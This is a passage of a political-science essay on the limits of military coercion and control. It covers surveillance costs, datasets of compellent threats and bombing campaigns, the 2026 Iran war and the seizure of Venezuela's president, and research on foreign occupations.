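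Better surveillance can also create more work, because someone has to check the people it flags. Suppose 30,000 of 30 million inhabitants are active insurgents, and the software correctly flags 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. The list then contains 27,000 insurgents and about 300,000 other people, so only about one in twelve is an insurgent. If the occupier arrests everyone on the list, most of those arrested will have done nothing, and by Kalyvas's argument some of them will go over to the other side.

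Lost output can also cancel the savings. If the territory produces $20,000 per person, its output is $600 billion a year, and a ruler that takes 30 percent collects $180 billion. If constant monitoring lowered output by 15 percent, the ruler would collect $27 billion less, which is as much as the software saved before counting the cost of the system.

The minimum falls if machines also do the arresting, guarding and administering. Automating 90 percent of that work would still leave a need for 60,000 people, and the total cost would be $6 billion for them plus the price of the machines. When machines could do this, if ever, can only be forecast.

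Automated enforcement would also change the loyalty problem. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) says that security forces limit a government because they can overthrow it, let others do so, or refuse its orders. Automation weakens all of these limits. The ruler in the example would have a tenth as many enforcers to pay and fear, but each of them would matter more, especially those who control the software. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) describes machine loyalty as a simulation that amounts, in human terms, to no loyalty at all. A ruler might therefore stop worrying about mutinies and start worrying about whether the system does what it should. Automated enforcement also couldn't make an engineer solve a problem, even if it could arrest her.

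If AI does lower the cost of control, the effect should show up differently in each of the six costs.

| Cost | Observation that would show AI lowering it | Result that could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Finding opponents | Each officer correctly identifies more active opponents, and independent evidence confirms who they are | More arrests, which may include many innocent people |
| Arresting and guarding | Fewer soldiers and guards keep the same places safe | A smaller force that has given up part of the territory |
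| Administering | Fewer officials collect the same taxes and settle the same number of disputes | Digital records of people who take their disputes to the rebels |
| Keeping agents loyal | Desertion, bribery and refusals to act fall without a rise in pay | Fewer reported cases, because commanders hide them |
| Damage from resistance | Attacks and sabotage fall compared with similar places without the system, and stay low | Attacks that move to the next district |
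| Lost output | Output per worker recovers faster than in similar places without the system | Longer recorded hours with no more production |

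## Datasets of military threats and bombing campaigns

A state that gets what it wants by threatening doesn't have to govern anyone. Several political scientists have estimated how often threats succeed, with results ranging from about 30 to 40 percent. They disagree about what counts as a threat, what counts as success and why stronger states don't succeed more often.

### What counts as a threat and as success

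*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 episodes in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened military force if it refused. The demand had to be explicit and the change had to be material. The dataset excludes China's 1950 warning to the United States not to cross into North Korea, because American troops had not yet crossed and could comply by staying where they were. It also excludes threats between states already at war and threats against rebels or terrorists. It includes threats that look insincere in hindsight, since the target may not have known that at the time.

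Sechser counted a threat as successful if the target complied with the main substance of the demands, and recorded separately whether the challenger achieved its demands by force. The American demand in 1990 that Iraq leave Kuwait is therefore a failed threat followed by a military success. Iran's release of the American embassy hostages in 1981 counts as neither a successful threat nor a military success, because the American threat to use force had faded by then.

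By this standard, 87 of the 210 threats succeeded, or 41.4 percent. Two studies of threats meant to deter attacks on a third country found success rates of 59 and 50 percent. That fits Schelling's claim that compellence is harder than deterrence, though Sechser calls the comparison tentative. The deterrence rates may be too high, because deterrent threats are also counted as successes when the opponent never intended to attack.

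Sechser then compared different kinds of challenger.

| Challenger | Successful threats | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more on its military than the target | 59 of 163 | 36% |
| Spent less than the target | 28 of 47 | 60% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target did not | 6 of 33 | 18% |
| Had no such nuclear advantage | 81 of 177 | 46% |
| Mobilized troops or staged maneuvers | 81 of 162 | 50% |
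| Did neither | 6 of 48 | 13% |
| Was a democracy | 26 of 65 | 40% |
| Was not a democracy | 61 of 145 | 42% |

Stronger challengers failed more often, as Goliath's Curse predicts. But the table shows one factor at a time, and the factors overlap. For example, states that mobilize are probably the ones that want the prize most, so the gap between 50 and 13 percent doesn't prove that mobilizing made the opponent give in.

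The episodes are also unevenly spread across countries and years. Japan, the Soviet Union and Britain account for a third of the pairings of challenger and target, and threats were most frequent in the late 1930s, when Germany and Japan were expanding. More than 90 percent of the cases appear in news reports from the time. Historians are least likely to find threats that worked in private, so the dataset may miss some successes.

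Earlier researchers mostly used two larger collections, Militarized Interstate Disputes and International Crisis Behavior. Many of them concluded that democracies make more believable threats, reasoning that voters punish leaders who bluff. In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, Downes and Sechser (2012) reexamined these collections and found few successful threats by democracies, and few threats of any kind. When they used Sechser's data, threats from democracies did no better than threats from other states.

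Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Standoffs*, report that about 85 percent of the observations in the crisis dataset and about 90 percent of those in the dispute dataset contain no coercive threat. Many of the disputes involve border clashes or trespassing fishing boats. The crisis dataset treats the 1964 rescue of hostages in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, because Belgian paratroopers used American planes and the Soviets denounced the operation, although the United States had demanded nothing from the Soviets. Many studies also treated the 1991 Gulf War as a successful use of coercive diplomacy, even though Iraq rejected the ultimatum and the coalition had to fight. Research that uses these data therefore mixes cases of defeating an opponent with cases of coercing one.

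The success rate also depends on whether a threat can count as successful if the challenger uses force. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted only full compliance without force, which lowers the rate to about 30 percent. The Soviet demand in 1968 that Czechoslovakia reverse its political reforms counts as a success under Sechser's earlier rule but as a failure under the later one, because Czechoslovakia complied only after the Soviet Union had invaded.

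### Why strong states can look weak in the data

Suppose a strong state has 100 disputes with its neighbors. In 50 of them, the neighbor expects to lose and gives way before the strong state makes a threat. The strong state makes threats in the other 50, and the neighbor complies in 18, so the recorded success rate is 36 percent.

A weaker state also has 100 disputes. None of its opponents gives way in advance, and it risks a threat only in the 30 where it has the best chance of success. Eighteen of those targets comply, a success rate of 60 percent.

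These rates match those of higher-spending and lower-spending challengers in Sechser's data, but the stronger state got its way in 68 of 100 disputes and the weaker one in 18. A selection effect makes the stronger state look less successful, because it won its easiest disputes without making a threat.

The real figures fit both the theory that power makes targets more stubborn and the theory that power works so well that only stubborn targets are left to threaten. To tell these apart, researchers would need a list of all disputes, including those that ended quietly because one side gave up. Selection can also inflate a strong state's recorded success rate, if the state avoids threatening opponents it expects to refuse.

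### Whether nuclear weapons help

Nuclear weapons are a useful test because they give their owner an enormous advantage in destructive power. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that threats by nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20 percent of the time, and threats by other challengers 32 percent. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16 percent, compared with 33 percent otherwise. After they controlled for conventional strength, the stakes, past conflicts and shows of force, the rates were 29 and 41 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. They conclude that nuclear weapons don't help with compellence, but not that they make it harder.

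Their explanation is that a nuclear weapon can destroy a disputed city but can't be used to capture it intact. Using one would also bring sanctions and isolation, usually over an issue that is not vital to the state making the demand. In 1968 the United States demanded that North Korea return the *Pueblo*, a navy ship it had seized. North Korea had little reason to fear a nuclear attack over one ship, and it refused.

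Sechser and Fuhrmann also checked whether nuclear states make demands that are harder to win. They found that 51 percent of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 percent for other states. A statistical model that estimated both which threats states make and which ones succeed gave similar results. These checks are useful, but they can't account for concessions that states made before being threatened. Sechser and Fuhrmann's judgment of what was at stake is also debatable. They consider the embassy hostages of little material value to Iran, but a revolutionary government might have found giving in to the United States very damaging.

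Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, object that these figures are weak evidence about nuclear threats, because only 6 of the 50 pairings with a nuclear-armed challenger involved one. They searched instead for demands that a state backed with an explicit or implied threat to use nuclear weapons, and found ten since 1945. Three succeeded: the American threat against Japan in 1945, the American threat over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a Soviet threat against China in 1969.

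They argue that such threats can work under two conditions. One is that the challenger cares a great deal and can use the threat to show it. Opponents who are weak or care little tend to drop out as a crisis escalates. Those who remain are fairly evenly matched, so arsenal size no longer predicts who will give way, and new information about how much each side cares can decide the outcome. In June 1969 Soviet bombers practiced attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear facilities, but China did not agree to resume border negotiations. In August the Soviets asked other countries how they would react to an attack on the real facilities, and China then returned to the talks.

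The other condition is surprise. Japan didn't take atomic bombs into account when it went to war, because it didn't know the United States would have them, but it had to after Hiroshima. On this argument, a new weapon gives its owner the most leverage over an opponent that is already committed to a fight and didn't expect the weapon. Later opponents will consider it before they enter a dispute. If that is right, revealing a military AI system in the middle of a crisis might help a state coerce one opponent without giving it a lasting advantage over others.

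With only ten cases, dropping or reclassifying one or two changes the success rate considerably. Downes and Glaser say that two of the failures barely qualify as nuclear threats. One was President Nixon's alert in October 1969, which he intended to make the Soviets press North Vietnam to settle. Nixon wanted to hide the alert from the American public, so he kept it so small that it looked like a bluff, and he never made clear to the Soviets what he wanted. Without these two cases, the success rate rises to 37.5 percent. But historians disagree about how much the atomic bombs, rather than the Soviet declaration of war, made Japan surrender. If Japan counts as a failure, the rate for the ten cases falls to 20 percent.

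Scholars also disagree about individual cases. Sechser counts the Soviet threat against France during the 1956 Suez crisis as a success, but Downes and Glaser count it as a failure because France very likely withdrew for other reasons.

Downes and Glaser address the missing cases, and doubt that many states have given in to a nuclear power before it made a threat. They argue that such a concession would have to be large, so scholars would probably have noticed it, and that a state could usually wait to see whether the threat came before conceding. This is fairly convincing for nuclear weapons, which states rarely threaten to use, but less so for ordinary military superiority, because a weak state may make many small concessions to a powerful neighbor without attracting attention.

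### Bombing

Sechser left out threats made during wars, so his data provide little evidence about bombing campaigns. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), Pape studied more than thirty such campaigns. He argued that bombing works by defeating the enemy's military strategy (denial) rather than by punishing its people or attacking its economy or leaders.

In *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, Horowitz and Reiter (2001) studied all attempts at coercion through air power from 1917 to 1999. They used a probit model, which estimates how each factor changes the probability of success while holding the others constant. Coercion was more likely to work when the target's military was more vulnerable, but the vulnerability of its civilians and its type of government made no difference. Attackers who demanded a change of leadership were less likely to succeed.

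The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013) quotes their count of 53 attempts, 19 of which (36 percent) succeeded. Even if these were a random sample, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24 to 49 percent. With so few cases, an analysis could easily miss a real but modest effect of civilian suffering, so the result supports Pape's claim about denial more strongly than his claim about punishment.

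The finding about leaders makes sense given the assurance problem. A leader who can keep his job by giving up a province may do so, but one who must give up his job has little to gain by complying. Demands that a leader step down appear in only 23 of the 210 episodes in Sechser's dataset, so there is the least evidence about the demands that come closest to taking over a country.

All these results depend on how researchers classify campaigns with several purposes and unclear endings. Four well-known cases show how much researchers can disagree.

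Rolling Thunder, the American bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968, did not stop the North from supporting the insurgents in the South. Scholars generally agree that it failed, but it is less clear whether it failed as punishment or as denial, because the United States wanted both to make the war more painful for the North and to cut its supply routes. If the campaign was punishment, its failure supports Pape's theory. If it was denial, the theory needs the further point that bombing can cut off little when insurgents use few supplies.

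In December 1972 the United States bombed Hanoi and Haiphong in Operation Linebacker II, and North Vietnam signed a peace agreement shortly afterwards. A coder who looks only at the signing can record a success, even though the agreement was almost identical to terms that North Vietnam had accepted three months earlier, and the North conquered the South two years later. Pape himself wrote in 1990 that the bombing made no substantial difference to the terms. He thought the strikes had worked by blunting the North's conventional offensive, which is closer to brute force than to coercion.

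Whether the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War succeeded depends on how much an opponent has to concede. After more than a month of bombing, and shortly before the coalition's ground attack, Iraq accepted a Soviet plan for withdrawing from Kuwait, on conditions that the United States rejected. The campaign can be called a partial success if this counts as a concession, but it was a failure if Iraq had to meet the coalition's demands.

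In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days until it agreed to withdraw its forces from Kosovo. Sechser and Fuhrmann count the original threat as a failure because NATO had to go to war, but a study of bombing could reasonably count the same war as a success. The war is also a difficult case for the argument that denial works better, since NATO did more lasting damage to bridges and power supplies than to the Serbian army in Kosovo. But Serbia also feared a ground invasion and had lost Russia's support, so the bombing of its infrastructure may not have been decisive.

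The 2026 air war on Iran is too recent to be in any of these datasets, but it has already produced similar disagreements about what the attackers demanded and what they got.

### Whether cheap force makes threats less believable

In *Cheap Threats* (2016), the political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues that America's record is disappointing because its threats reveal little about its determination. She attributes this to volunteer soldiers, contractors, precision weapons, drones, allies and deficit spending, which let the United States fight wars with relatively little sacrifice.

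Suppose a determined state would accept losses of up to 50 to get its way and a half-hearted one only 5. If making a threat carries expected losses of 20, only the determined state will make one, so the target can tell that the threat is serious. If better weapons cut those expected losses to 2, both states will make the threat, and the target can't tell from it whether the state is determined.

Using the International Crisis Behavior data, Chamberlain found that American threats succeeded 55 percent of the time during the Cold War and 25 percent afterwards. Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, a review of her book, points out that these rates represent six successes in 11 cases and two in eight. If the true rate had been the same in both periods, chance alone would produce a gap this large or larger about one time in five. The same percentages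 in four times as many cases would have been fairly convincing evidence of a real difference.

He also disputes three of the six Cold War successes. In 1953 the United States supposedly made a secret nuclear threat to end the Korean War, but there is no evidence that it reached China. India's prime minister, who was meant to pass it on, denied doing so. In 1970 American ships moved to the Mediterranean as Syrian tanks were invading Jordan. Sechser says that the ships were meant to deter the Soviet Union, and that mechanical breakdowns and Jordanian resistance stopped the tanks. The third case, Linebacker II, does not meet Chamberlain's own rule that a target has to give in before the threat is carried out, because North Vietnam signed after the bombing.

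Without these three cases, the Cold War success rate falls to 27 percent, almost the same as the later rate. Sechser has a rival theory to defend, and he concedes that the three cases are ambiguous rather than clear failures. But if three debatable coding decisions can remove nearly all of the difference, there is too little data to show that American threats became less effective as war became cheaper.

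Sechser also questions the logic, because an opponent has little reason to doubt that the United States will use force if doing so takes little sacrifice. Chamberlain answers that opponents doubt the United States' willingness to keep fighting. Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi both expected the Americans to do some bombing and then go home.

Sechser concludes from this that American force is not cheap enough. The United States could bomb Libya in 2011 at little risk, but occupying the country with an army would have been very expensive, and President Obama said publicly that he would not do it. Gaddafi therefore had good reason to doubt American staying power. Some scholars expect drones to reduce part of this doubt by making threats more believable, because a state can keep using them for a long time at low cost. But if opponents hold out because they don't expect an occupation, making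 it cheaper to hold and govern territory would strengthen a threat more than making it cheaper to bomb.

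## Two cases from 2026: the war on Iran and the seizure of Venezuela's president

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other officials and commanders. The next day President Trump said the war would last about four weeks and end with regime change, according to The National's *The illusion of the easy war* (2026). Nine months later Khamenei's son ruled Iran, the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports, and Iran was attacking ships in the Strait of Hormuz. In January the United States had seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his successor began meeting American demands within days.

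### How much the strikes destroyed

The United States had not had to fight for control of the sky in a generation, but it won control of the air over Iran in less than 100 hours, according to The Cipher Brief's *Iran Exposed a New Reality for U.S. Air Power*. In the first month, American and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets, about 430 a day, and the United States fired more than 850 Tomahawk cruise missiles, according to *The Iran War's Hard Lessons* (Boot, 2026).

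Iran quickly replaced its dead leader with his son, Mojtaba Khamenei, on March 8. It fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American bases, and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. American and allied defenses shot down more than 6,000 drones, according to JINSA's *What the Iran War Shows About the Future of Warfighting*, but dozens and perhaps hundreds hit infrastructure in Arab states.

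How many missiles Iran lost is much less clear. Trump told reporters that perhaps 18 or 19 percent of its missile capability remained. In May, a confidential CIA assessment estimated that roughly 70 percent of the missiles and 75 percent of the mobile launchers had survived. Iran had also reopened nearly all its underground missile stores and regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the strait. These figures come from leaks to the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*, collected in *Square Peg in a Round Hole* by the pseudonymous military blogger Secretary of Defense Rock (2026). The CIA may be wrong too, but counts of targets struck can overstate lasting damage, because they include collapsed tunnel entrances that Iran can dig out again.

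By mid-October the war had killed 21 American service members and more than a thousand Iranian civilians, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Victory of Asymmetry in the Iran War*. The Pentagon put its spending on the war at $48.3 billion by November.

### AI in the targeting

The *Washington Post* reported in March that American forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System against Iran. The software combines satellite images with other intelligence to propose and rank targets. Anthropic's language model Claude ran inside it. The Israeli military used target-generating software in earlier wars, but the role of such software in this war is less clear.

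There are no reliable figures for how many of the 13,000 targets the software proposed, how many of its proposals officers rejected, or how many were mistakes. Without them, nobody outside the two militaries can say how much of the campaign's speed came from AI.

*In Iran, air power fails America once again*, by the defense scholar Arquilla (2026), describes the war as another failure of strategic bombing, one that advances in AI did not prevent. That is fair but incomplete. Software that finds targets faster helps a side destroy things, but destroying targets could not achieve most of the aims that the United States and Israel missed. A *Foreign Affairs* essay, which Minval Politika's *США наступили на старые грабли* presents in Russian, goes further and warns that AI and new weapons create an illusion of complete control over the battlefield. If so, AI may make such wars more likely without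 making them easier to win, though one war is weak evidence for that.

### From ceasefire to blockade

A two-week ceasefire began on April 8. Talks in Islamabad failed a few days later, and the United States responded with a naval blockade of Iran. On April 21 it announced an indefinite ceasefire, and on June 17 the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war and lift both blockades. The memorandum lasted until July 8, when the ceasefire collapsed after Iran attacked commercial ships in the strait, and by July 25 both sides were striking each other again (McCallion, 2026, *Time To Abandon Coercion As America's Default Strategy*).

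The dispute then narrowed to the Strait of Hormuz. In late July Oman and Qatar tried to broker a compromise, but Iran insisted that ships use a route under its control, according to *US and Iran seek Hormuz compromise as Trump keeps military option open* (Eichner and Ben Ari, 2026). In September negotiators in New York discussed a phased deal in which Iran would let ships through and the United States would lift its blockade. Neither country wanted to give up its leverage first, according to *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade* (2026), a Reuters report published by MarineLink.

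By this point each side was trying to compel the other. The United States was blocking Iran's trade to get the strait opened, and Iran was blocking the strait to end the blockade and the sanctions. Fearon's idea of an unenforceable promise fits the deadlock well, since the last agreement had just collapsed. Carrying out a deal in stages reduces the risk from cheating for some concessions, because either side could restore its blockade within days if the other broke the deal. Stages help much less with enriched uranium, which Iran could not easily get back after handing it over.

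In late November Iran's army chief, Amir Hatami, ordered tighter control of the strait until the United States accepted seven Iranian conditions, according to Mediafax's *Iranul ordonă înăsprirea blocadei din Strâmtoarea Ormuz* (2026), which also reports that 114 ships crossed with American help between November 19 and 21. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) lists an end to sanctions and to the blockade among the conditions. Yeni Şafak's *Trump inclined to resume Iran strikes after New Year if no deal* reports that Trump said he was inclined to resume strikes after the New Year if there was no deal, and that he encouraged Iranians who had begun protesting again. On November 26 an American aircraft disabled a cargo ship that was trying to run the blockade. The next day an adviser to the supreme leader ruled out reopening the strait, as Shafaq News' *Tehran rules out Hormuz reopening, rejects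 US blockade* (2026) reports. On December 1 Qatar said it was still trying to revive the talks, according to Khaleej Times' *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks, despite months-long break* (2026).

### Which aims the attackers reached

Officials gave different aims for the war, and the aims changed. In the first week Secretary of State Marco Rubio listed four: destroying Iran's air force, its navy and its missile factories, and severely reducing its ability to launch missiles. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, said the purpose was to degrade and destroy Iran's ability to project military power. The British defense think tank RUSI thought that Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, were also betting that bombing alone could break the government's ability to repress its people (*US and Israeli Strikes on Iran*, 2026). A later RUSI commentary,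 *Four Alternative End States in Iran* (2026), defined success on the nuclear program as international inspections and the surrender of Iran's stockpile to the United States.

| Aim | Whose | Result by December 1, 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy the air force | US | Reached in effect | Control of the air in under 100 hours (The Cipher Brief) |
| Destroy the navy | US | Partly reached | Heavy losses (Homeland Security Newswire), but its forces still threaten shipping (ABC News) |
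| Severely reduce missile launches | US | Partly reached | Significant damage (Homeland Security Newswire), but perhaps 70 percent of missiles survived (Secretary of Defense Rock) |
| Destroy missile factories | US | Partly reached | Weaker forces overall (Homeland Security Newswire), but Iran finished assembling some new missiles (Secretary of Defense Rock) |
| Degrade and destroy the ability to project power | US | Partly reached | Fewer weapons, but Iran attacked Bahrain in November (ABC News) |
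| Change the regime | US and Israel | Not reached | Khamenei's son is supreme leader (Shafaq News) |
| Break the government's ability to repress | US and Israel | Not reached | New protests in November, but no change of government (Yeni Şafak) |
| End the nuclear program | US and Israel | Not reached | No peace deal to provide inspections or a handover (Khaleej Times) |
| Reopen the strait (added during the war) | US | Partly reached | 114 assisted crossings in three days (Mediafax) |

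The first five aims needed only brute force, and the attackers reached or partly reached all of them. The other four depended on Iranians choosing to surrender uranium, leave ships alone or overthrow their rulers. The only progress on these has been in the strait, and it comes from American escorts, since Iran has not complied.

### Whether bombing failed or the aims were wrong

In October Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at RUSI, argued that strikes from a distance rarely force a government to submit, especially when it has dispersed its forces or moved them underground. Felesteen's Arabic summary, *تحليل*, credits his article to *Foreign Affairs*. A Chinese digest of what appears to be the same article, 凤凰网's *美媒：伊朗战争的真正教训* (2026), credits it to *Foreign Policy* and adds that a bombed state can now often rely on foreign trade, intelligence and weapons to soften the damage.

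Bronk still thinks air power is decisive against a regular army that has to take or hold ground, and he warns against taking the failure to achieve sweeping political aims as a sign that the air forces are weak. Schmitt (2026), in *Strategic Attack on Iran*, similarly calls airpower "both essential and insufficient".

Other analysts blame the politicians. In Fair Observer's *Israeli and American Air Power Fail Iran Regime Change*, a commentator named Hoskins describes a mismatch between means and ends rather than a failure of execution. William McRaven, a retired American admiral, complained that the objectives kept shifting and that Washington had not consulted its allies, according to Tehran Times' *The limits of American power*, an Iranian account of his essay. Breaking Defense (2026) faults the planning, because the United States had a detailed plan for destroying Iranian forces but no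 serious plan for Iran's campaign of disruption. The National returns to Mack's argument about unequal stakes, saying that Iran fought for its survival while the United States committed only a small part of its strength for a short time.

These readings agree on nearly all the facts but differ over whether a better policy with the same weapons would have made Iran comply. There are reasons to doubt it. If the United States had stuck to Rubio's four aims and stopped in April, it could have declared a good deal of success without Iran's signature. But Iran closed the strait in response to the war, so the United States would still have needed Iran to reopen it. Modest aims don't remove the need for compellence if the opponent can create a new problem that only it can easily end.

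Occupying Iran, which has about 90 million people, would have required about 1.8 million troops under the rule of thumb of 20 per 1,000 residents. The entire active-duty American military has about 1.3 million. Iran's leaders could therefore be fairly confident that nobody would occupy the whole country, much as Sechser argued about Gaddafi.

The demand for regime change probably did the most to harden Iran's position, as Horowitz and Reiter's finding about such demands suggests. The strikes also began after weeks of negotiations, which gave Iran another reason to distrust American promises.

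The pressure may also need more time to work. Military Strategy Magazine points out that Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, did not fall until October 2000, more than a year after NATO's bombing ended, and that he fell through domestic politics. The blockade is hurting Iran's economy, and Iranian officials know it. But if Iran gives way in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much the bombing contributed.

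### Venezuela

On January 3, 2026, in Operation Absolute Resolve, American aircraft struck Venezuelan air defenses while special forces seized Maduro and his wife in Caracas and flew them to New York to face drug charges. No Americans died. Cuba said 32 of its personnel, some of them Maduro's guards, were killed. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that the military had used Claude in the operation, but Claude's role is unclear.

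Trump said the United States would "run" the country, but he left the existing government in place under the vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, and warned that she could fare worse than Maduro if she did not cooperate. The United States was already stopping tankers that carried Venezuelan oil, the government's main source of income.

Rodríguez first demanded Maduro's return, then offered to cooperate. Within a week Trump announced that Venezuela would hand over 30 to 50 million barrels of oil, to be sold under American control, and the government began releasing political prisoners. At the end of January the legislature gave private companies a larger role in the oil industry, and in February it passed an amnesty law. By the end of February Rodríguez had not set a date for a presidential election.

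In Venezuela, the United States combined brute force with compellence. It seized the president and then made limited demands of the officials who remained, who could comply quickly and keep their jobs. In Iran, the attackers killed the leader but kept calling for the end of the system that his successor led.

Other differences could explain the outcome just as well. Venezuela has no equivalent of the Strait of Hormuz, so it could do little to hurt the United States in return. Several press reports described contacts between American officials and members of Maduro's circle before the raid, and some of them may have been glad to see him go. If the United States chose to act partly because it expected a cooperative successor, Venezuela illustrates the selection effect that distorts the datasets of threats.

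The two cases differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. Together they show that breaking a country's defenses and removing its leader sometimes produces obedience, but not always. Both cases are unfinished, and Venezuela's early concessions could stop if Rodríguez lost power or the American threat faded.

Neither case tests whether the United States could govern a hostile population. American officials influenced what Venezuela did with its oil, but Venezuelan ministers, judges and police, most of whom had worked for Maduro, went on running the country.

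## Occupations counted and compared: Germany, Japan and Iraq

In Venezuela the United States removed the president but left his officials in office. In Iraq in 2003 it removed the president, his party and his army, and then governed the country for more than a year. A month before the invasion General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff, told the Senate that an occupation would take "several hundred thousand troops". Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, replied that it wasn't logical to need as many troops after a war as during it. Much of the debate that followed was about Germany and Japan, which the United States had occupied successfully after 1945.

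### Counting occupations

Edelstein's *Occupational Hazards* (2004) examined how typical the successes in Germany and Japan were. He searched the wars since 1815 for occupations by a foreign power that intended to leave, excluding United Nations missions and territories held only until a debt was paid. Of the 24 cases he could judge, he counted 7 as successes (29 percent), 4 as mixed and 13 as failures (54 percent).

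In his coding, an occupation succeeds if its long-term gains for the occupier justify the money spent, lives lost, opportunities missed and rivalries created. The gains have to last after the troops leave, and an occupier gets some credit for achieving lesser goals than it started with.

Edelstein's test for a successful occupation is different from a test of control. Britain governed Egypt for 72 years, mostly with fewer than 10,000 troops, but Edelstein counts the occupation as a failure because it was long and costly and fueled Egyptian nationalism. The historian Niall Ferguson calls it a success because Britain kept the Suez Canal. Edelstein also counts the Soviet occupation of eastern Austria as a failure because Austrian voters rejected communism, although the Soviet Union had 200,000 troops there and extracted reparations. A failure rate of 54 percent therefore doesn't mean that people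 disobeyed the occupier in 54 percent of cases.

The dataset also omits conquerors who planned to stay, such as Germany in wartime France. Liberman's evidence that ruthless rulers can make a conquered society work for them comes from such conquests. So the 24 cases provide little evidence about what an occupier can achieve if it is willing to be brutal indefinitely.

Edelstein explains the results by a shortage of time. Occupations usually need years to achieve anything, but the longer they last, the more the inhabitants resent them and the more impatient voters at home become. He proposes three conditions that make both sides more patient: the inhabitants believe they need the occupier's help, usually because war has wrecked their country; they and the occupier fear the same outside enemy; and they believe the occupier will leave and hand power to an independent local government.

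| Condition | Success | Mixed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhabitants needed help | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Needed help in part | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Did not need help | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Shared outside enemy | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| No threat | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Threat from inside the territory | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Highly credible promise to leave | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderately credible promise | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Promise not credible | 0 | 2 | 10 |

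All nine occupations that had none of the three conditions failed. This is a strong pattern, but there are several reasons to discount it.

Edelstein himself says the conditions are effects of success as well as causes. People are more likely to think they need an occupier who is doing a good job. Knowing how an occupation ended may also affect how a historian judges the inhabitants' early attitudes.

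The effect of a shared outside enemy is hard to separate from the effects of the period. All seven cases with such an enemy began between 1943 and 1945, and in most of them the enemy was the Soviet Union. Anything else particular to the end of the Second World War, such as American wealth or general exhaustion, would produce the same row in the table.

The dates also weaken another of his findings. He notes that occupiers who tried to rebuild a country's politics and economy did better than those who only wanted to keep it from becoming a threat. Nine of the 17 ambitious occupations had at least mixed success, compared with two of the seven limited ones. But all six full successes among the ambitious occupations date from the 1940s. Of the nine that began in other decades, two had mixed results and seven failed.

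The three conditions can't account for every case. France after Napoleon's defeat and Germany after the First World War are coded the same on all three, but the occupation of France succeeded and the occupation of Germany failed. Edelstein attributes the German failure to disagreements among the occupiers, which is a fourth condition.

Making a promise to leave credible is a version of the assurance problem from coercion theory. British governments declared their intention to leave Egypt nearly 120 times between 1882 and 1907, and stayed until 1954. A firm deadline is not much better, because an occupier in full control loses little by breaking it, and if people believe it, opponents can wait it out. The 1995 peace agreement for Bosnia gave the foreign troops twelve months, and the former enemies used the time to prepare for another war. Edelstein prefers a gradual handover that depends on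 cooperation. From 1943 the Allies returned parts of southern Italy to Italian administration as the front moved north, which showed people farther north what they could expect. A gradual handover works only if each side trusts the other to do its part.

### Why removing a government is easier than replacing it

Patricia Sullivan, in *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007), argues that strong states lose limited wars when their aims require their opponent's compliance. A government can estimate fairly well how many lives and how much money it will take to seize a city or overthrow a ruler, because that depends mostly on forces it can count. The lives and money needed to change how people behave depend on how much those people will endure, which is easy to underestimate. A strong state that guesses too low loses far more lives and money than it expected and gives up. Her evidence, from wars and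 interventions by major powers since 1945, supports the argument.

Alexander Downes reached a similarly gloomy conclusion about foreign-imposed regime change in *Catastrophic Success* (2021), which covers two centuries of cases. He finds that it makes civil war in the target country and the violent removal of its later leaders more likely, without making conflict between the intervening and target countries less likely. He gives two reasons. Overthrowing a government can break up its army, which leaves thousands of armed men with no employer. And a leader whom foreigners install has to satisfy both them and his own people, who usually want different things.

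Interveners tend to choose countries already in trouble, so some of those civil wars might have happened anyway. But both of Downes's reasons involve steps that historians can check in individual cases, and the first is easy to recognize in Iraq.

Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, attribute the decline in states' victories over insurgents to the kind of army that modern states have built. They studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths and rebels who fought as guerrillas. Great powers defeated the rebels in 81 percent of cases before the First World War and 40 percent after it. The rate for other states fell from 80 to 33 percent.

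Their explanation is that older armies lived off the land. Soldiers who had to buy or seize food every day got to know local people, languages and quarrels, so they had a better idea of whom to reward and punish. A mechanized army brings its own fuel and food and moves in vehicles, so it meets fewer people and learns less. Lyall and Wilson call this "information starvation", and it is another thing that can cause Kalyvas's identification problem for a ruler.

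To test this, they ranked armies since 1918 by the number of soldiers per armored vehicle. Moving from the least to the most mechanized group halved the estimated chance of victory, but the margin of error is wide, from a drop of 7 percent to one of 89 percent. For the broader shift from older to mechanized armies, the range is 33 to 155 percent, although no probability can fall by more than 100 percent. These results are therefore better evidence that mechanization lowers the chance of victory than of how much it does.

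In the same data, being a foreign occupier lowered the estimated chance of victory by 59 percent after 1918 but had no clear effect in the earlier period. This fits the idea that occupation became harder as nationalism spread. It also suggests that two changes coincided, since armies acquired trucks and tanks in the same decades that colonized peoples began demanding independence.

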